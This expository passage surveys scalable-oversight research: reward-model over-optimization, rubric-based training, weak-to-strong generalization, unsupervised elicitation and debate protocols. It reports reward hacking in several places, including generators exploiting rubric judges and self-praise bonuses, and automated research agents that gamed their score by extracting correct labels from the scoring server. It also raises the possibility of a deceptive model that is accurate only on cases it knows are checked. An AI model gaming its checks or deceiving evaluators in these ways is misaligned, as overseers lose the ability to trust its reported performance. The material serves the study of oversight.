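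Verifiers recognized correct answers more reliably on easy problems. One reason may be that they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they reject a correct answer that differs from their own wrong one. A verifier that works this way benefits little when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

The generator's strength mattered most for catching errors. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, wrong answers from weak generators contained contradictions, while those from strong generators reasoned coherently from an early mistake. The models are from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern also held for the study's reasoning models.

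A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium generators. At the extremes, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter verifier, because very easy problems left little to gain and both verifiers did poorly on very hard ones. These extremes resemble the redundant and useless zones of the redundancy objection, with a useful range between them. But that range depends on the generator, so a verifier that is useful now may stop being useful with a stronger generator.

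### Optimizing too hard

A generator trained against a reward model drifts toward answers the model overrates, just as one trained against human raters drifts toward answers they overrate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two of them each appear 49% of the time, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks these two correctly. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but the reward model scores it highest because of a misleading feature.

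With these numbers, best-of-n sampling first raises average quality and then lowers it as n grows, while the reward model's average score keeps rising. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.74. The best-scored of four answers averages 0.84, because the better of the two common answers usually scores highest. With 100 answers, there is an 87% chance that the bad answer is among them, and average quality drops to 0.47.

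This is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on a larger scale. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model took the raters' place. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized generators against the smaller ones, and looked at what happened to the gold score. With best-of-n sampling, it closely followed

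R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the noise in the raters' choices). The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early.

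More recent work explains how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad and colleagues modeled the problem as choosing among answers whose qualities follow a bell curve. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. A developer should therefore loosen the limit only as fast as log M grows. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. It implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

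In both studies the gold model is a substitute for the human raters, so the experiments measure what is lost in imitating the raters. Any errors that human raters make about the truth are additional.

The rise and fall is not inevitable. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The harm comes from errors that favor the answers optimization selects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, a reward that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly can misgrade all the others and still give nearly the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. If the reward reverses the ranking among the best answers, performance collapses as optimization continues.

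The original generator rarely produces such answers, so the first round of ratings contains few of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard remedy is to collect fresh human feedback during training, which is slow and expensive. Reward modeling then saves less labor, because the developer has to keep paying raters as the generator changes.

### Breaking the judgment into a rubric

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria. Another model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. A rubric for traffic reports might give a weight of 1 to naming the source of the traffic counts and 3 to justifying the main forecasting assumption. A report that does only the first scores 1/4. Each criterion can be easier to check than the whole report, so a rubric could extend oversight if its criteria cover what matters.

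Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics by having a model compare two excellent answers and add criteria that separated them, then repeating this with several varied pairs. On health questions, the generator trained with the refined rubrics beat a reference model 34% of the time, up from 22% with the original rubrics. The refinement also reduced over-optimization. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, which may inflate the result. But the score also improved on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors.

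Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways rubrics go wrong. In one, the verifier misapplies the criteria. They trained a generator on medical questions with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and compared the verifier's verdicts with those of three stronger models. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak verifier had newly credited. By the end, all three rejected 65%. With a stronger verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

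The other problem is the rubric itself, which a better verifier did not fix. After training with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% checked for errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. In this case the rubric moved the hard judgment from rating answers to writing criteria. The judges were all AI models, so their preference for the original is strong evidence of a problem but does not settle which answers were better.

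Training with a known bias can show the damage more directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a bonus for a chosen feature, such as praising its own answer. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary rubric training, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

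Developers can check whether the generator is exploiting its judge by occasionally regrading its answers with a stronger one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the answers every 20 training steps, and a widening gap between the two judges' scores indicates that the generator is exploiting the weaker judge. This method would miss errors that both judges share.

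### Sending only the doubtful answers to an expensive judge

Developers can also check every answer with a cheap verifier and send only some to an expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) analyzes a cheap verifier that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The paper first assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The best policy is then to reject answers that score below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper threshold and send the rest to the expensive verifier. If it is worth ten expensive checks to avoid accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9.

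A calibrated verifier reduces the need for full review only when its scores are close to 0 or 1. If half of all answers are correct, a verifier that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every answer still needs a full review.

Kiyani and colleagues define a mistake as a disagreement with the expensive verifier, so the scheme cannot improve on that verifier's judgment. It can still improve accuracy for the same amount of expert time. In the example of 1,000 traffic reports and 4,000 hours of economists' time, economists who spend four hours on each report reach 250 wrong verdicts. Suppose instead that a model decides 900 reports and gets 90% of them right, while economists spend forty hours on each of the 100 most doubtful ones and get 95% right. That leaves 95 wrong verdicts. The developer can test whether a real model could reach 90% by giving some of the reports it judged confidently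 a full review.

Kiyani and colleagues build such tests into their algorithm. It occasionally sends a case the cheap verifier is confident about to the expensive verifier, and moves the thresholds if the cheap verdict was wrong. This keeps both error rates near chosen targets without assuming anything about the cheap verifier's quality. If the cheap verifier is poor, the algorithm has to call the expensive one more often, which reduces the savings. The guarantee covers error rates over many answers, so the algorithm could still accept a rare and very harmful one.

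The timing of checks can matter more than their number. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when a verifier compared possible actions only in the closing phase, which made up 4% of the steps. When the verifier checked every five steps, covering 21% of the steps, the agents solved slightly fewer tasks, 75.0%.

The model that decides what to escalate also needs an incentive to look for errors. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between a solver, which can gain from a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor, which loses some reward for each audit. At equilibrium, doubling the difference between the solver's reward and its punishment leaves the share of good answers unchanged, because the stronger deterrent makes auditing less worthwhile and the auditor does half as much of it.

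That balance is unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. On programming problems, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best alternative. For work that no program can check, they suggest that a debate or another judge could settle the audits. Mistakes in those judgments would then also affect what the solver learns.

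## Weak-to-strong generalization: learning more than the supervisor's labels contain

A reward model reproduces the errors that its raters share. Weak-to-strong generalization is the hope that a more capable model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, can avoid reproducing the supervisor's errors by using what it learned in pretraining. Where that happens, the first premise of the redundancy objection is false, because the scheme's verdicts are more reliable than the judgments they are based on.

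### Small models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by analogy. A small model took the place of the human supervisor, and a large one took the place of an AI system more capable than people. The experiment had three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task, meaning that they continued its training on examples of that task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labeled new examples and got some of them wrong.
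2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, indicates what the larger model can do with good supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

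If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

The added value in this example is 18 points, but PGR can also be high when the added value is small. If the supervisor's accuracy were 88%, the student's 89.8% and the ceiling model's 90%, PGR would be 0.9, but the student would add only 1.8 points. Even with a PGR of 1, the student would be wrong as often as the ceiling model.

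Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They ran experiments on 22 language benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
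|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
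| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss rewards the student for committing to its own answer even when that answer differs from the label. For the largest students, the training target eventually weighted the supervisor's label at one quarter and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no, at three quarters.

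Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but none of the techniques for improving the results worked on all three kinds of task. Results were weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers would use the method. Burns and colleagues could not explain why students did so much better on the language benchmarks, and concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

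### Why a student can beat its labels

A student model that can already do the task learns little about it from the labels. A large language model has been trained on many right and wrong answers to science questions, so a few thousand labels mainly indicate that the developer wants to know which answers are right, not which are well written. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest models did about as well on many benchmarks with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, which suggests that they had most of the knowledge before fine-tuning.

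This also makes the results look better than they might for superhuman abilities. People have probably discussed similar benchmark questions online, but nobody has written down answers that are beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues therefore tested an image-classifying student built on a vision model that had seen no labels in pretraining. Its supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, labeled 56.6% of images correctly. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 0.42), so a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers before.

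The student also has to avoid learning the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When they flipped correct labels at random, the errors had no pattern to learn, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a supervisor whose predictions the student could reproduce exactly, the student improved very little on its labels. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although training rewarded them for matching the labels.

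### A theorem that ties the gain to disagreement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

They consider tasks in which the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let f be the true function, w the supervisor's predictions and s the student's predictions after training. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference, d(g, h) = E[(g(x) − h(x))²]. The student picks s from a set F, which contains every function it can learn by fine-tuning. The theorem makes three assumptions:

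- F is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in F is also in F. This holds if fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer of the network.
- F contains the true function f.
- The student finds the function in F that is closest to w, which in general takes unlimited data.

It follows that

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w)

The student's error is thus smaller than the supervisor's by at least d(s, w), which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

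The proof is short. For any t between 0 and 1, the function s + t(f − s) is a weighted average of s and f. It therefore belongs to F and cannot be closer to w than s is. Its distance from w is

d(s, w) + 2t · E[(f − s)(s − w)] + t² · d(s, f)

If the expectation in the middle were negative, a small enough t would bring the expression below d(s, w), which is impossible, so the expectation is at least zero. Setting t = 1 turns the function into f and the expression into the supervisor's error, d(w, f), which must therefore be at least d(s, w) + d(s, f).

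A small invented example shows the effect of the assumptions. The two inputs, −1 and 1, are equally likely, and the student can only learn functions of the form ax. The student chooses the value of a that best fits the supervisor's predictions.

| Case | Truth | Supervisor | Student | Misfit | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student can't copy the error | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
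| Student can copy the error | −1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Student can't learn the truth | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the student can't reproduce the supervisor's error, it halves it. When it can, it gains nothing.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit on simulated data and real molecular data. They also proved a version of the result for limited data and a true function slightly outside F. This version has extra error terms that shrink as the data grow and as F comes closer to containing the true function. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, which covers yes-or-no verdicts.

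A developer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but the misfit alone doesn't show whether the student has improved on the supervisor. In the example, the supervisor, the student and the misfit are the same when the student can't copy the error as when it can't learn the truth. The two cases differ only in what the correct answers are, yet the student is more accurate than the supervisor in the first and less accurate in the second. Charikar and colleagues produced a loss in experiments by swapping the two models, after which the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. Students also lost accuracy without a swap when pretraining data were scarce, because the larger network then learned a worse representation of the data than the smaller one. A developer therefore can't infer from size alone that the student is the better model. Relying on the theorem requires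 knowing that the student can represent the truth, which for a hard task may be as difficult to establish as the answers themselves.

### Errors that are easy to learn

Suppose economists' twenty-minute reviews favor confident summaries. A student model trained on those reviews could learn to tell good reports from bad ones, or to predict which reports the economists will approve. Both rules fit the correct verdicts, but only the second fits the incorrect ones, so training favors it.

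Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's label to each question, which made the label trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Students may also pick up more errors as training continues. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment required correct labels. Using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR 10 points lower. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with bounds for classification. In its analysis, both the weak model's quality and training too long on the weak labels limit the student.

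The problem could be worse with human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones, because they learn from so much human writing. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results.

### Training on easy cases and trusting the hard ones

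Developers can avoid wrong labels by training only on cases that people can label correctly. They then depend on easy-to-hard generalization, hoping that what a model learns from easy cases will carry over to hard ones. With this approach, only the training examples have to be easy to check.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty based on how well people solve them. They trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A developer who could check only puzzles rated up to 1500 would have seen the improvement but not that it disappeared above 2000.

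Results on the language benchmarks were more encouraging. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test, although including harder examples usually helped.

### Eliciting answers without labels

Other methods do without outside labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a dataset by itself and then fine-tuned it on those labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score

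U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others (the sum of the log probabilities), and I counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, less often as the search goes on.

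The method reached 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to school math problems, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. The researchers also had the model guess which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which models are much better than people. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 79.7% without their help. The researchers could measure this gain only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

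They also trained a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant in this way, without human preference labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. These scores came from a production reward model, so they depend on that model's accuracy.

The method fails when the developer wants something that the model has no reason to treat as important. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the model's accuracy was no better than chance. A few human labels could have conveyed this preference, but coherence alone cannot.

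In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in both label-free and easy-to-hard methods. Some of these methods used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could recognize truth in other subjects.

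They built datasets, each with one of three problems that developers are likely to meet in practice. Some had a feature more prominent than truth. For example, when the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Others had very unequal numbers of good and bad examples, such as computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe. A third kind mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether the methods would report less confidence in the opinions.

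All the existing methods did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones, and none was reliable on any of the three problems. Combining several label-free predictors, or label-free training with easy-to-hard training, helped only partly. Sorting by political leaning can be perfectly coherent, so a high coherence score doesn't show that the model has found the truth. Some label-free probes also don't determine which end of their scale means "true", and Canavan and colleagues had to use correct labels to decide.

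A small contest in April 2026 shows how hard elicitation can be for someone who can't check the answer. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes how entrants had to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete an Ancient Greek exercise without using any knowledge of the language. The model kept getting accents wrong, although it placed them all correctly when it translated the same passage from English. There were a little over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Entrants typically asked the model to look for mistakes, or had it generate many answers and choose the best. The organizer could get the right answer by prodding the model several times, but had to know when to stop.

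Opus 4.7, released about a week later, also got the exercise wrong at first, but solved it on the first try after the organizer turned on a setting that lets the model reason before answering. Better models may therefore avoid some of these failures. But entrants who knew no Greek couldn't directly tell that the new answer was right and the earlier ones wrong.

### AI agents that searched for better methods

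In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned weak-to-strong research to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to improve PGR when a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on predicting which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and after five days they reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

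One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as a noisy measurement. It estimates the probability that the label is wrong from features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the label. It then combines the label with that prediction using Bayes' rule, trains the student on the result, and repeats the procedure with the student's improved predictions.

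The agents' success did not always carry over to new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code. One of the top methods raised accuracy by only half a point, which was within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. They suspect that this was because they used a simple way of eliciting the model's opinion.

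The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they disqualified such entries. But some methods that exploited patterns in the math and code data did well on separate tests with harder or different problems, so success on a harder test set is not enough to show that a method learned the intended skill.

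The students in this study trained without correct labels, but the agents chose the training methods using a score that depends on those labels. Burns and colleagues likewise checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half the language benchmarks. Both studies therefore relied partly on a reliable verifier. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents could substantially reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, but these agents also relied on a score, which came from public benchmarks. Plans to train AI researchers on checkable work and trust them elsewhere would need this kind of success to extend to work that has no such score.

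### Checking the generalization instead of the answers

The redundancy objection applies again when a developer tests whether the method worked. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, and a developer who has them could train on them directly and reach the strong ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization would then be needed only on tasks where no one could confirm that it works.

Testing a student can take far fewer correct answers than training it or checking everything it produces. Suppose economists spend twenty minutes judging each of 1,000 new traffic reports and are right on 600. A student trained on their earlier verdicts disagrees with them on 300. Only these disagreements affect the difference in accuracy, because the student and the economists are right or wrong together on the other 700. The developer picks 50 of the disagreements at random and has each one fully checked, which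 takes forty hours per report. That is 2,000 hours in total, compared with 40,000 for checking all 1,000 reports. If the student is right in 40 of the 50, it is probably right in about 240 of the 300 disagreements, and the economists in about 60. The student's overall accuracy is then about 78%, with a margin of error of roughly seven points.

In this situation, checking the generalization is much easier than checking the answers, and the method extends oversight. The test still misses 160 reports on which the student and the economists agree and are both wrong, and these may include the errors that were easiest to learn. To find them, the developer also has to check some of the reports on which they agree.

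For answers that nobody can check even with great effort, the evidence has to come from easier tasks. A developer could hide the correct labels for tasks of increasing difficulty, predict how well the student will do at each level, and then use the labels to check the predictions. The chess puzzles show that success can stop somewhere above the training range. Trends also differ between tasks. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language benchmarks but less on chess. Several correct predictions on varied tasks would be good evidence for the next step up in difficulty, but weaker evidence for a large jump.

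Tests like Canavan and colleagues' add another kind of evidence by checking whether a student given a tempting wrong rule learns it instead of the truth. They only cover wrong rules that someone has thought of.

All of this evidence depends on the student behaving the same way whether or not people can check its answers. Burns and colleagues assume in their plan for using the method that pretrained models are not deceptive. If a model could recognize the checkable cases and had a reason to be accurate only on those, it could pass all of these tests and still mislead people about the rest.

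## Debate: proofs that a long computation can be checked cheaply

Debate reduces what the verifier has to judge, whereas weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor's judgments as they are and relies on the student to improve on them. In a debate, two AI models dispute an answer and narrow their disagreement to a point that the verifier can settle. Researchers have proved how much checking this can save, and their theorems contradict the strong form of the redundancy objection.

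### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with four steps:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two models. Developers would train the models by having them debate copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Because human time is expensive, a reward model could judge most of the training debates.

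Suppose someone asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of destinations. But if both models always choose their best reply, the outcome of that line reflects all the replies they could have made. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

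The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for each setting, but they also use complexity theory to estimate how much a judge could gain if the claim were true.

### NP and PSPACE

For this analysis, they replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computation and assumed that both play optimally.

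Working alone, H can answer questions in P, which are quick to solve. If a single model supplies an answer with evidence, H can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, but direct judging does not extend beyond NP.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A computer could try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would settle the question, because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game.

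Each added statement lets the judge answer harder questions. Here q is the question, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no":

| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice has a winning reply at every turn, whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

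The last row gives the theorem that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. The theorem follows from the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game of this kind.

Counting primes shows how such a debate can work. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, which is about a million. Suppose Alice claims 82,026. She must say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The correct counts add up to 82,025, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points it out. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does 20 additions and one test instead of about a million tests.

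To check a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need only about 1,000 additions and one longer test. But the debaters would have to know the counts, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside NP, but nobody has proved it. The related question of whether P equals NP is also open, as Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

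### Cross-examination

In the prime-counting debate, the judge has to follow every round. In cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

To make this precise, suppose the computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. Everyone knows how the gates are connected. Take a circuit with three gates and the input bits 1, 0, 1, 1:

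- Gate 1 is the AND of the first two bits, which is 0.
- Gate 2 is the AND of the last two bits, which is 1.
- Gate 3, the output, is the OR of gates 1 and 2, which is 1.

Alice wants the judge to believe that the output is 0, but whatever values she reports for the other gates, at least one gate will be wrong. If she reports the gates as 0, 1, 0, Bob points to gate 3, because 0 OR 1 is 1. If she reports 0, 0, 0, gate 3 is consistent with its inputs, but gate 2 is wrong, because 1 AND 1 is 1.

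The same holds for a circuit of any size. If Alice's output is false, some gate must be the first, in order, where her value differs from the true value. The inputs to that gate are all correct, so her value does not follow from them, and the judge will see this if Bob points there. If Alice has reported every gate correctly, any gate Bob names will pass. Whichever debater is honest can therefore force the right verdict.

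Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, used this argument to measure how much a judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict on every input. In cross-examination, the judge reads the number of the gate that Bob names, which takes log₂(size) bits, then the value of that gate and its two inputs. So

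DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f. With 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Without the debaters, someone would have to evaluate about a million gates.

Alice still has to write down a million values. In another debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, she and Bob instead take turns choosing a path from the output gate back to a single input bit. The length of their transcript depends only on the circuit's depth, but the judge has to read all of it. If the 2²⁰ gates were arranged in 1,024 layers, the judge could have to read 1,025 bits instead of 23.

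### How little the judge has to read

If f depends on all n bits of its input, the judge in any debate that decides f must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can look at fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the judge could never look at some input bit, the debate would have the same outcome whatever that bit was, even though the right answer sometimes depends on it. Allowing the judge to make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only 3 bits.

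Brown-Cohen and colleagues also determined exactly which functions need only a logarithmic amount of reading:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that may depend only on the length of the input. O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that these problems need so little reading by applying cross-examination to the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out every step of the judge's own program, and Bob points to a mistake in it. For the converse, they noted that a judge who reads so few bits can look at only a polynomial number of positions. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds the judge would never read, and a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice, can describe everything the judge might do.

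The paper sums up the result as around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic, since 20 is the minimum and the theorem allows any constant multiple of that. If the judge's program needed n³ gates, the upper bound for a million bits would be 63 queries, which is still very few.

These bounds give a counterexample to the strong form of the redundancy objection. Take the question of whether a random string of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of ones. Without a debate, a judge who reads 23 of the bits can only guess, because the unread bits are equally likely to make the total odd or even. The judge's accuracy stays at 50% until they have read every bit. A circuit with just under 2²⁰ gates computes the answer by combining the bits two at a time, so with a debate, reading 23 bits is enough for 100% accuracy, provided one debater is honest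 and makes no mistakes. Checking the answer with a debate therefore takes far less work than solving the problem or checking the answer unaided. This conclusion doesn't depend on the unproved belief that PSPACE is larger than NP.

However, the example leaves out the debaters' computation. Alice evaluates the whole circuit, and Bob has to do the same to find her mistake. A judge with a computer would simply count the ones. If the checking budget includes all the computation, debate uses more of it than counting does. Debate is worth doing only when the judge's attention is far more valuable than the debaters' computation, as it is when the steps need human judgment.

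### Steps that need human judgment

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) models such work as a computation that can consult a human-judgment oracle, an idealized source that answers small questions as a human would. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people. The judge asks actual people, so the aim is for the judge to ask as few questions as possible.

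"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if the whole computation takes T steps, the honest debater can win with O(T log T) steps of work, and the judge needs only a constant number of oracle calls. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have limited work to do. The protocol again uses cross-examination, and people check the disputed step if it involves human judgment. Under the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might have needed a brute-force search that no real model could finish. This protocol removes that need, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

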